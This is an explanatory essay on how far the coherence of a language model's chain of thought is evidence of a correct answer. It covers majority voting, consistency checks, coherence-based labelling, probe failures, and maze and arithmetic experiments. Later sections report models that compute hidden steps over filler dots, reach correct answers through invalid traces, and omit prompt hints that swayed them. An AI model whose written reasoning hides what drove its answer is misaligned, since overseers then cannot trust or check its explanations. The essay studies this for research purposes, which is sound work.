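Peter Klein and Ted Warfield also argued against coherentism in 1994, on different grounds. In their example, a detective has good evidence that a Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, including several eyewitnesses, but a credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this witness mistook for him. The detective's beliefs now fit together better, but they are less likely to all be true, because there is one more that could be false.

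Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, replied that wanting true beliefs is different from wanting a system with no false ones, which one could pursue by believing almost nothing. Discovering the twin makes it more likely that Dunnit did it, without making any of the detective's other beliefs less likely. Both arguments apply to chains of thought. If each step has a 99% chance of being right regardless of the others, a chain of 20 steps has an 82% chance of containing no error, and a chain of 100 steps only 37%. But the longer chain may include checks that make its final answer more likely to be right.

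Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved more general results. They assumed that the witnesses are independent and somewhat reliable, and that other things are equal. Even then, no measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses report can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Bovens and Hartmann found pairs of stories in which the witnesses' reliability determines which story is more likely to be true. Whichever story a measure rates as more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability.

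Olsson's version varies the prior probability of the claim. On a measure proposed by Tomoji Shogenji, two reports of the same claim are more coherent the less likely the claim was beforehand, since agreement on something surprising is more striking. If two of the detective's independent witnesses accuse Smith and there are ten equally likely suspects, the coherence of their reports is 10 and the probability that Smith did it is 64%. With two equally likely suspects, the coherence falls to 2, but the probability rises to 94%.

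Huemer objects that this comparison is unfair because it doesn't hold fixed the prior probability of each claim, which is separate from coherence. When the priors are fixed, he argues, Shogenji's measure does track truth. He also doubts that coherence depends only on what the reports say, since five witnesses who each tell a story once make it more coherent than one witness who tells it five times. Even on the stricter reading, the impossibility theorems allow a looser connection between coherence and probability. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually came with higher probability on almost all the established measures. Bovens and Hartmann themselves say in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* that coherence boosts confidence, other things being equal, when the sources are independent and partly reliable. For a reader of model output, whether those conditions hold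 matters more than which measure of coherence is best.

### The steps of a single chain

In *Against Coherence*, Olsson doubted that human memories are independent in the required way. Someone who seems to remember one thing is more likely to "remember" other things that fit it, as Huemer (2006) summarises the point in a review of the book. A chain of thought has the same problem in a more extreme form, because the model writes every step after reading all the earlier ones.

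The trace that starts from 12 butterflies instead of 9 concludes that 8 are left. If it ended with a check, such as "4 flew away and 8 are left, which makes 12," the check would agree with the earlier steps, but the model would have calculated all of them from the 12. These steps are like witnesses who always copy, so ten more sentences like them would add no evidence about how many butterflies Erica saw.

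Some steps provide better evidence. The question stays in the model's input, so the model can go back to it and write "Wait, Erica saw 9." It can also solve the problem another way, such as by noting that two thirds of the butterflies remain and that two thirds of 9 is 6. Because such a step draws partly on the problem itself, its agreement with the earlier answer is some evidence that the answer is correct. It is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent source, because the model had already read the 6 when it wrote the check. It is hard to tell how much weaker from the text alone.

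Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, ran seven models on four benchmarks and scored the coherence of their traces with a classifier that looked for contradictions between consecutive sentences. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, this score had no statistically significant correlation with the accuracy of the final answers. The result is fairly weak evidence, because 28 averages can hide a relationship among individual traces, and Şenol and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores from classifiers of this type matched human judgements only moderately. But it is what we would expect if most wrong traces are like the 12 butterflies example, where every sentence follows smoothly from the one before.

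### Repeated samples and majority voting

Separate chains avoid the copying problem because the model writes each one without the others in its context. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, now also known as *majority voting*. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the user takes the most common final answer.

Suppose there are only two possible answers. If a single chain is right 60% of the time, the majority of three chains is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 chains is right about 98% of the time. If a single chain is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. With more possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes as long as the wrong votes are scattered, which is Lewis's point about the number of stories a false witness could tell.

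Wrong votes often agree with one another, because all the chains come from the same model. In the survey of students who like basketball or chess, a model that tends to count the overlap twice might give the same wrong total in 70% of its chains. A thousand chains would then produce an overwhelming majority for that total. The chains would share a source of error without having copied one another, like the witnesses who had all seen Smith's photograph. A large vote identifies the model's most common answer with near certainty. Whether that answer is right depends on the model's competence at the problem, so agreement among its samples cannot by itself establish that competence.

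Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, looked for a way to rescue right answers that are in the minority. They cut each chain off after three quarters of its tokens, had the model write the rest again, and gave more weight to answers that came back. They tested five reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems, and in all 20 combinations right answers came back more often than wrong ones. For example, the open model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones on a set of olympiad-level science problems. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the figures were 95.5% and 61.7%. (These are averages over problems on which the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.)

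Rewriting the ending is like asking a second witness who has read three quarters of the first one's statement, so some agreement is expected even when the answer is wrong. On AIME, a right answer is about 1.5 times as likely to be repeated as a wrong one, which makes repetition about as strong evidence as agreement from the witness who copies half the time. On the science problems the ratio is about 3, but for the smaller model Nemotron2-9B it is 1.2 on the same problems, so repetition there is hardly evidence.

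A modest signal can still help a vote. Iwase and colleagues proved that with two possible answers and enough samples, their weighted vote finds the right one whenever the share of right first attempts exceeds

*r*(wrong) / (*r*(right) + *r*(wrong))

where *r* is the rate at which answers of each kind come back. With the rates 66% and 22% the threshold is about 25%, while ordinary majority voting needs more than 50%. In their experiments the method reached the accuracy at which majority voting levels off with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. It cannot help when a model repeats its mistakes as reliably as its correct answers.

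### Contradictions as evidence of error

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because when two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if we don't know the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this to test models on questions where correctness is hard to judge. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, GPT-4 forecasts in which sports records both rose and fell over time, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

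*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out such checks for probabilities. If F(P) is the probability that a model gives to an event P, then:

- F(P) and F(not P) should add up to 1.
- Two wordings of the same question should get the same probability.
- If P implies Q, F(P) should be no higher than F(Q).
- F(P) + F(Q) should equal F(P or Q) + F(P and Q).

If a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of no rain, at least one of those numbers is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. Passing the checks proves much less, because a program that answered 50% to every question would pass all four without using any information about the weather.

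In *ChaosBench-Logic* (Thomas, 2026), GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 70B answered less consistently when asked to write out their reasoning. The benchmark contains 621 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about 30 mathematical systems, such as whether a given system is chaotic, periodic or random. Chaotic systems follow fixed rules and only look random, so a model that calls a system both chaotic and random contradicts the definitions. Some questions form dialogues of three to six turns, and a model passes a dialogue only if it gets every turn right. With a chain of thought, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 88.2%, and the share of dialogues it passed fell from 69.4% to 53.1%. For LLaMA-3 70B, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.5%, and the share of dialogues passed fell from 75.5% to 65.3%.

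The drop in dialogues may not be a separate failure, because GPT-4's lower accuracy could account for its result. A model that is right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get through between 47% and 69% of such dialogues without a mistake. The experiment shows that a chain of thought doesn't always help with consistency, but it is a poor guide to how current models behave, because both models are old and neither is a reasoning model.

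### Labels chosen for coherence

The best evidence in favour of coherence comes from a method that uses it to train models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had received no further training, and a set of unlabelled claims. A claim might be a proposed solution to a school arithmetic problem, and the task is to label it true or false. The algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, never sees the correct labels. It searches for the labels that fit together best, according to the score

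U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

D is the set of labelled claims. P(D) measures mutual predictability. To compute it, the algorithm hides each label in turn, calculates the probability the model assigns to it given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model can recognise, such as mathematical correctness. I(D) counts contradictions, for instance when two different answers to the same problem are both labelled "true". The constant α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradiction.

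Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm improves one set step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to an old one, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in the light of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of relabelling the two claims and takes the one with the highest score.
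4. It keeps the change if the total score goes up. If the score goes down, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, so as not to get stuck, but less and less often as the search proceeds.

Llama models that Wen and colleagues trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on the correct ones. They reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for models trained on correct labels. On arithmetic solutions, they reached 77.0%, compared with 78.1%. For picking the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the method scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human annotators' labels. When the task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written, the model was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for five human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude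 4 Sonnet. A separate reward model rated it, on average, as highly as a version trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower ones on mathematics and code.

Labels chosen only for their agreement were mostly right, even though the pretrained models were often no better than chance when asked about one claim at a time without examples. This result supports BonJour less than it first appears to, because the models were not worthless witnesses. They had learned from an enormous amount of human text to distinguish true claims from false ones, but they had no indication of which distinction the task called for. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of such methods, similarly calls the whole procedure semi-supervised. The search uses no labels, but it relies on a pretrained model, and the pretraining data supplied the connection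 with the facts. "Coherence" also has a narrower meaning here than usual, namely predictability according to a particular model, which a reader could not judge from the labels alone.

The failures fit this explanation. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and had the algorithm label which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects good poems with the sun. The contradiction count was also necessary on some tasks. Without it, the search for helpful responses almost always ended with the same label on every comparison, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

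### Consistent features other than truth

An earlier method relied on logical consistency and did not use mutual predictability. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), on the grounds that truth has consistency properties which few other features in a language model are likely to share. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" (*x*⁺) and one in "No" (*x*⁻). A probe reads the model's internal activity on each text and outputs a probability *p* that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

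[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero, which rules out answering 50% to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy this condition perfectly. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the total loss is zero. The probe is completely consistent, but its output depends on the number of letters in the question rather than on the correct answer.

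The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether training finds them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that a probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes instead detected which word had been added, with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the text mentioned what a person named Alice thought of the film, and the probes detected Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a standard statistical technique that ignores consistency made much the same predictions as contrast-consistent search. This suggests that the consistency condition contributed little and that both methods picked out whatever feature was most prominent in the model's activity.

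Wen and colleagues cite this criticism and present mutual predictability as the answer to it. It clearly helps, since in their comparison their method reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA and contrast-consistent search only 63%. But Farquhar and colleagues had a deeper worry about future methods. Representing what various people believe, including the adherents of a political party or a superstition, helps a model predict internet text. Those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, and labels that followed them could be just as easy for the model to predict. The TruthfulQA result is some reassurance, because the questions involve popular misconceptions that could have produced such labels, and the search still mostly settled on the truth. Wen and colleagues could establish that only because they had the correct answers, and they still want humans to check that a model has understood a concept as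 intended.

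## Mazes and school arithmetic: correct answers after invalid steps

Checking a chain of thought is harder than checking true-or-false labels. Someone has to decide what each step means and whether it follows from the problem, and a reasoning model may write dozens of pages of informal English about one question. Researchers also rarely know what data a large model was trained on, so they cannot be sure that a test problem is new to it.

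Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on problems they generate themselves, with worked solutions in a rigid format. A program can then check every step of the traces these models write, and the researchers know exactly which test problems are out of distribution. This lets them count how often a correct answer follows an invalid trace.

### Finding a path through a maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The training traces came from A* (pronounced "A-star"), a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has finished with. For each open cell *n* it computes

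f(*n*) = g(*n*) + h(*n*)

where g(*n*) is the number of steps from the start to *n*, and h(*n*) is the number of steps from *n* to the goal if there were no walls. A cell that is 5 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, scores 5 + 7 = 12. A* closes the open cell with the lowest score, adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, and repeats this until it closes the goal. The trace has one entry for every cell that A* opens or closes.

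The checker replays the trace entry by entry. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, jumps to a non-neighbouring cell, closes a cell that was never open, or leads to a different path from the model's answer. The answer counts as correct if it is a legal path to the goal, even if a shorter one exists.

Each model had about 380 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 500,000 mazes. One model was trained only on mazes of corridors without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm. Another was trained only on grids with randomly scattered walls. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a version of each on *swapped* traces, in which every maze came with its own correct path but another maze's search trace. They tested all four models on five types of maze. The table gives the share of correct answers and, in brackets, the share of those correct answers that had a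 valid trace. The swapped models never produced a valid trace.

| Test mazes | Trained on corridors, correct traces | Trained on corridors, swapped traces | Trained on random walls, correct traces | Trained on random walls, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors (Wilson's algorithm) | 79.9% (97.7%) | 83.3% | 40.8% (89.0%) | 45.8% |
| Corridors with many short dead ends | 83.2% (97.2%) | 85.0% | 44.6% (93.0%) | 51.0% |
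| Long corridors with few branches | 54.0% (92.0%) | 52.6% | 19.9% (85.4%) | 29.0% |
| Caves with open chambers | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% (85.2%) | 95.4% |
| Random walls | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% (81.1%) | 89.1% |

Valmeekam and colleagues report "a pronounced lack of correlation" between correct answers and valid traces, but their figures for the models trained on correct traces suggest a closer link. Across all five types of maze, the model trained on corridors produced valid traces for about 96% of its correct answers and only a few per cent of its wrong ones. So on a familiar kind of maze, a correct answer was good evidence of a valid trace.

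A correct answer was much weaker evidence of a valid trace on longer problems. In a separate experiment, the training traces were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes that needed traces of the same length, the model answered 68% correctly, and 88% of those correct answers had valid traces. On mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it answered 16% correctly, and only 52% of those correct answers had valid traces.

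A model trained only on the answers to corridor mazes solved 10% of mazes of that type. Training a model to first write out a swapped trace, which is a search of a different maze, raised this to 83%. Mixing correct and swapped traces in the training data worked less well than using only one kind, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces help a model through their consistency, not their meaning.

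They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths, much as DeepSeek rewarded only correct final answers. The model trained on corridors with correct traces improved from 80% to 90% accuracy on its own type of maze, and about 98% of its correct answers still had valid traces. The accuracy of the model trained on random walls rose from 56% to 89%, while its trace validity fell from 81% to 43%. The swapped model trained on corridors reached 99.5% accuracy without writing a single valid trace. Rewarding only correct answers can therefore improve a model's accuracy while making its traces less valid.

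A long trace does not reliably show that the model worked hard on a hard problem, though readers often take it that way. On corridor mazes, the model trained on corridors wrote longer traces when A* needed a longer search, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (where 1 means exactly the same order). On random-wall mazes, the correlation was 0.02. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave the model 100 grids with no walls between the start and the goal. It solved five, and on many of the others it wrote until it ran out of space.

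### A problem about manatees

A path through a maze is not much like the written reasoning that people read. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran similar experiments on school arithmetic. They used iGSM, a generator of word problems that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Physics of Language Models*. One of its problems, slightly reworded, states that:

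- each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is a part of the intestine);
- each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea;
- each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees;
- each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. To keep the numbers small, iGSM counts modulo 23, which means subtracting 23 until the result is below 23. A valid trace runs as follows:

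1. Each manatee has 18 ilea.
2. Each salt marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees.
3. Each manatee has 21 salivary glands.
4. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which is 16 modulo 23.
5. Each salt marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which is 14 modulo 23.

The problem doesn't include the number of organs in a manatee. The solver has to work out that ilea and salivary glands are both organs and add their numbers, ignoring the irrelevant information about walruses.

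Because a program generated the problem, it also has the *dependency graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity computed from it. Here the arrows into "organs per manatee" come from ilea and salivary glands, and the arrows into the final answer come from manatees per marsh and organs per manatee. No arrows lead from the walruses to the answer. A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

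- Every name that a step uses has a definition in an earlier step.
- Each step uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph prescribes.
- The arithmetic is right.
- The trace ends with the quantity in the question.

Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic check, and a reader could catch the mistake without seeing the problem. But suppose that in step 4 the model adds the ilea to the number of manatees per marsh, when it should add them to the salivary glands. Both numbers are 21, so the sum and the final answer come out right and the text looks fine. Only a comparison with the problem shows that the step makes no sense. (The program doesn't check whether a step combines its inputs in the right way, so a few traces count as valid and still end in a wrong answer.)

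Puduppully and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on problems of up to 15 operations, always with valid traces. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several levels.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid traces | Invalid traces that pass every check of the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 19 |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 200 |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 384 |

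At 23 operations, a reader who has only the text of a trace and knows that the final answer is correct can reject 366 of the 750 invalid traces, mostly because they contain garbled steps. That leaves 2,010 correct answers with coherent-looking traces (2,376 − 366), of which 384, or 19%, have invalid traces. At 15 operations, the edge of the training range, the same calculation gives 19 out of 4,046, or less than 0.5%. A reader who learned to trust the model on familiar problems would be wrong about nearly one in five coherent-looking traces on the longest problems, with no sign of the errors in the text.

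The 19% figure partly reflects how iGSM builds its problems. In 377 of the 384 traces, a step used the wrong input. The final answer was usually still correct because the wrong input led to the same value as the right one (234 cases) or because the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero (119 cases). Zero is a common value in iGSM and is the correct answer to about 15% of its problems. In problems with fewer such coincidences, more of these mistakes would make the answer wrong, so a correct answer would be better evidence of a valid trace.

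A valid trace was still a good sign of a correct answer. On 23-operation problems, 68% of correct answers had valid traces, compared with 6% of wrong ones, so a valid trace was about 11 times as likely when the answer was right. But to use this evidence, a reader needs the problem and a way to check the steps against it.

The size of the gap may also depend on how well the model has learned. Ye and colleagues reported that their model got both the trace and the answer right on 77% of problems with 23 operations. Puduppully and colleagues used the same recipe but reached only 40%. In a second run, their model answered 47% of these problems correctly, compared with 58% in the first, but in both runs 68% of the correct answers had valid traces.

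### Do short solutions show planning?

Ye and colleagues had drawn a much more favourable conclusion from iGSM. Their models solved problems longer than any in the training data. Even at 15 operations, the benchmark has at least 7 billion solution templates, too many for a small model to memorise. The models' solutions also left out irrelevant quantities like the walruses almost every time. Ye and colleagues took this as evidence of planning, because a model that computes only the necessary quantities must work out in advance which ones the question requires. Their probes supported this interpretation, since they could predict from the model's internal activity, before it had written its first step, whether a given quantity was necessary, with about 95% accuracy or more.

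Puduppully and colleagues object that the training traces never contained unnecessary steps either. When they trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its own traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. This shows that models adopt the style of the solutions they learn from, but not that the original model was unable to plan, since a student taught to calculate everything will do so whether or not she could have picked out the necessary steps.

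As a better test, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. In every training problem, the question asks for the quantity at the end of the dependency graph, on which nothing else depends. A model could therefore leave out the walruses by always computing towards that last quantity and ignoring the question. If the manatee problem instead asked only for the number of salivary glands, the trace should stop after step 3.

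The models took more unnecessary steps on these re-asked problems. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems in which they computed at least one unnecessary quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in a version with more irrelevant sentences, from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities they computed lay on the way to the original question, compared with only 18% to 28% of the unnecessary quantities available. The models clearly had some tendency to compute towards the end of the graph.

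Puduppully and colleagues conclude that short solutions are not enough to establish planning. But even in the harder version, about 90% of the correctly answered problems had no unnecessary steps, which a model that ignored the question could hardly have achieved. The figures fit a model that usually selects what the question requires and sometimes falls back on habit. Ye and colleagues had also run the re-asked test, and found that when a model computed an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually already classed it as necessary. So the mistake was often present inside the model before it appeared in the text, which they could not have learned from the trace alone.

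### Swapped and scrambled traces in arithmetic

Swapped traces had worked at least as well as correct ones in mazes, so Puduppully and colleagues tried them in arithmetic too. They also trained models on scrambled traces, in which they shuffled the words and numbers in the opening sentences of each solution and left the rest unchanged. The table shows the share of correct answers. For comparison, a program that always answered 0 would get about 15% right.

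| Operations | Correct traces | First 10% of sentences scrambled | First 30% scrambled | Swapped traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 81.7% | 87.6% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 74.9% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 83.9% | 43.5% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 60.1% | 27.8% | 17.4% | 17.7% |

Swapped traces did not help here. The 82% in the top row comes mainly from short problems, which the model could solve without any working, and a model that wrote no trace scored slightly higher. On problems longer than those in training, the swapped-trace model did barely better than always answering 0, while correct traces helped a great deal.

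The scrambled traces were never valid, yet they helped a great deal. The models learned to write a jumble of word fragments and numbers followed by a few orderly steps. In one example, two of those steps used the correct values, 13 and 22, for quantities the model had never worked out in any readable way. A trace can therefore help a model even if people can't read it.

Puduppully and colleagues attribute the difference between mazes and arithmetic to how the problems get harder. Longer arithmetic problems require more steps, each of which depends on the one before, while the unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on a grid of the same size. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass, so the content of the trace should matter more as problems get longer. This is plausible, but the maze study tested longer problems only on models trained on correct traces,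 so it doesn't show whether the swapped models would have collapsed too.

The advantage of swapped traces also did not carry over to a larger model. Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 corridor mazes, this time with traces in English. On long corridors with few branches, it solved 99% of the mazes after training on correct traces, 77% after training on swapped traces and 78% after training on answers alone. They describe these results as largely consistent with their main findings, but only the correct traces improved on training with answers alone, by 21 percentage points. The model may have seen mazes in pretraining, which would explain why it did so well without traces.

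### Dots in place of words

A trace about the wrong maze raised a small model's accuracy from 10% to 83%, possibly because every extra token lets the network do more computation, regardless of the token's meaning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this idea by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots.

The main task is called 3SUM. The model sees a list of items such as 05, 75, 22 and 13 and must say whether any three of them have digits that add up to a number ending in 0 in every position. Here 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. With twelve items of three digits each, a small model was right 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% of the time when dots came before the answer.

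The dots help because the network can add a different pair of items at each dot, all at the same time, and then look for a third item that completes one of the pairs. This works only if no sum depends on the result of another. When a model writes "13" in a chain of thought, that result becomes input for the next step, but a dot carries no result forward. Dots therefore cannot replace a long series of steps that build on one another. Pfau and colleagues also found it hard to teach models to use dots. Their models learned to do so only when half of the training examples spelled out the sums of the pairs, and commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from dots.

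Larger models have since acquired the skill without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" With dots or a counting sequence before the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on these questions and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Some other gains were small, such as from 21% to 24% when the model had to look up two facts and add them.

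Brauer and colleagues then looked for the missing steps inside the models. They translated the internal activity at the dots into the words and numbers it most resembled, and had another language model interpret the resulting list. This recovered the intermediate values, such as Mozart's age, in 82% to 94% of cases. They also copied the activity at the dots from one question into another with a different fact. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of likely outputs, so this activity influenced the answer.

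Dots are an extreme case because nobody would mistake them for an explanation. But a model that can compute over dots could presumably also compute over ordinary sentences unrelated to the calculation. The experiments show that this is possible for problems with a few steps, but not how often it happens when a model writes normal prose.

### New combinations of familiar steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used an even simpler world of letter strings and two operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the trace includes the string produced by the first.

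Small models trained from scratch did this perfectly for combinations in their training data and almost never for new ones. One model was trained on every combination except moving a letter twice. On that combination, its intermediate string was always right, but its final answer was right only 0.01% of the time. Another model was trained only on replacing letters and then moving one. On problems that required the reverse order, its intermediate string was always wrong and its final answer was always right. This is possible because the order doesn't affect the result. APPLE becomes CCYRN by way of either NCCYR or PPLEA.

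Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem, which says that with high probability

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as the training data grow

where *B* is the largest possible error and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem limits how badly a model can do on similar problems. It doesn't imply that a model will fail on different ones. For an entirely new combination Δ is 1, so the theorem says only that the error is at most about twice the largest possible error, which is true of any model.

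The experiments are better evidence, but training in a world with two operations puts very little pressure on a model to learn each operation separately. The iGSM models, which trained on a vast variety of problems, could apply what they had learned to longer ones, although less and less reliably. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model generally learned a new combination quickly once examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data. A model that needs so few examples has probably learned something more useful than a list of solutions.

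### What small models say about large ones

Drawing on such results, the group behind the maze study urges researchers to stop describing the tokens before an answer as "reasoning" or "thinking" (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). In the group's view, these tokens are additions to the prompt that training has selected because they make a correct answer more likely, and they can do this without meaning anything to a person. When the tokens read like sensible reasoning, the model may be imitating how people write. The group recommends that users ignore the trace and check the answer.

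They also warn that traces create false trust. In a study they describe, people who could not check the answers themselves were more likely to accept them when shown a trace or a summary of one, whether or not the answers were right. In another, the long traces of DeepSeek's R1 were the most useful for training other models, but people found them the hardest to follow.

The swapped and scrambled traces show that a trace can be useful without being valid or readable. Kambhampati and colleagues grant that some traces may be meaningful, but their advice to ignore all traces goes further than the evidence supports. In the arithmetic study, valid traces went with correct answers much more often than with wrong ones, and models that learned from correct traces did far better on long problems than models that learned from swapped ones. Readers also can't always check the answer alone, because in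 much research and legal work the only practical way to check an answer is to go through the argument for it.

The models in all of these experiments are tiny and were trained only on mazes, manatees or strings of letters. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not transfer directly to the largest models, and Ye and colleagues said the same of their more optimistic results. Large models are trained on many kinds of argument, and their developers often reward them for correct answers instead of training them to copy a fixed format, so the percentages are weak evidence about any current product.

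The objection is weaker against the finding that validity declines on unfamiliar problems. Although the small models had clean training data, a simple format and no incentive to hide anything, their correct answers came with invalid traces more often as the problems grew longer. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern in the mazes. After training on correct traces, all of its correct answers on corridor mazes had valid traces, but only 34% did in the caves. A large model is trained on a much wider range of material, so fewer of the questions people ask will be unfamiliar to it, but they usually can't tell which ones are.

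## Hints, contradictory answers and mental arithmetic: stated reasons and actual ones

In the maze and arithmetic experiments, a program could check whether each step of a trace followed from the problem, but not whether the model had used those steps to reach its answer. A trace can pass every such check and still be unfaithful, as when a model copies its answer from a note and then writes out a tidy division. To test faithfulness, researchers have to find out what produced the answer without relying on the model's own explanation.

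### How people explain their own choices

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which researchers knew what had influenced people's behaviour and could compare it with the reasons those people gave. In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

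Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour the way an onlooker would, by picking a cause that seems plausible. Many of these explanations are right, because the plausible cause is often the real one.

A more dramatic case involves a patient whose surgeons had treated his severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres connecting the two halves of his brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed him two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. When asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right half controls. He explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The shovel was a good match for the snow, but the half of his brain that spoke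 had not seen the snow, so it made up a reason.

### Hints in the question

Experimenters can add something to a prompt that influences a language model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, as Barez and colleagues describe. They reordered the options in the prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on the question they had to answer. Their accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%, and their chains of thought justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

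Unlike those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models. Chen and colleagues tested both in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Chains that didn't mention the hint tended to be longer.

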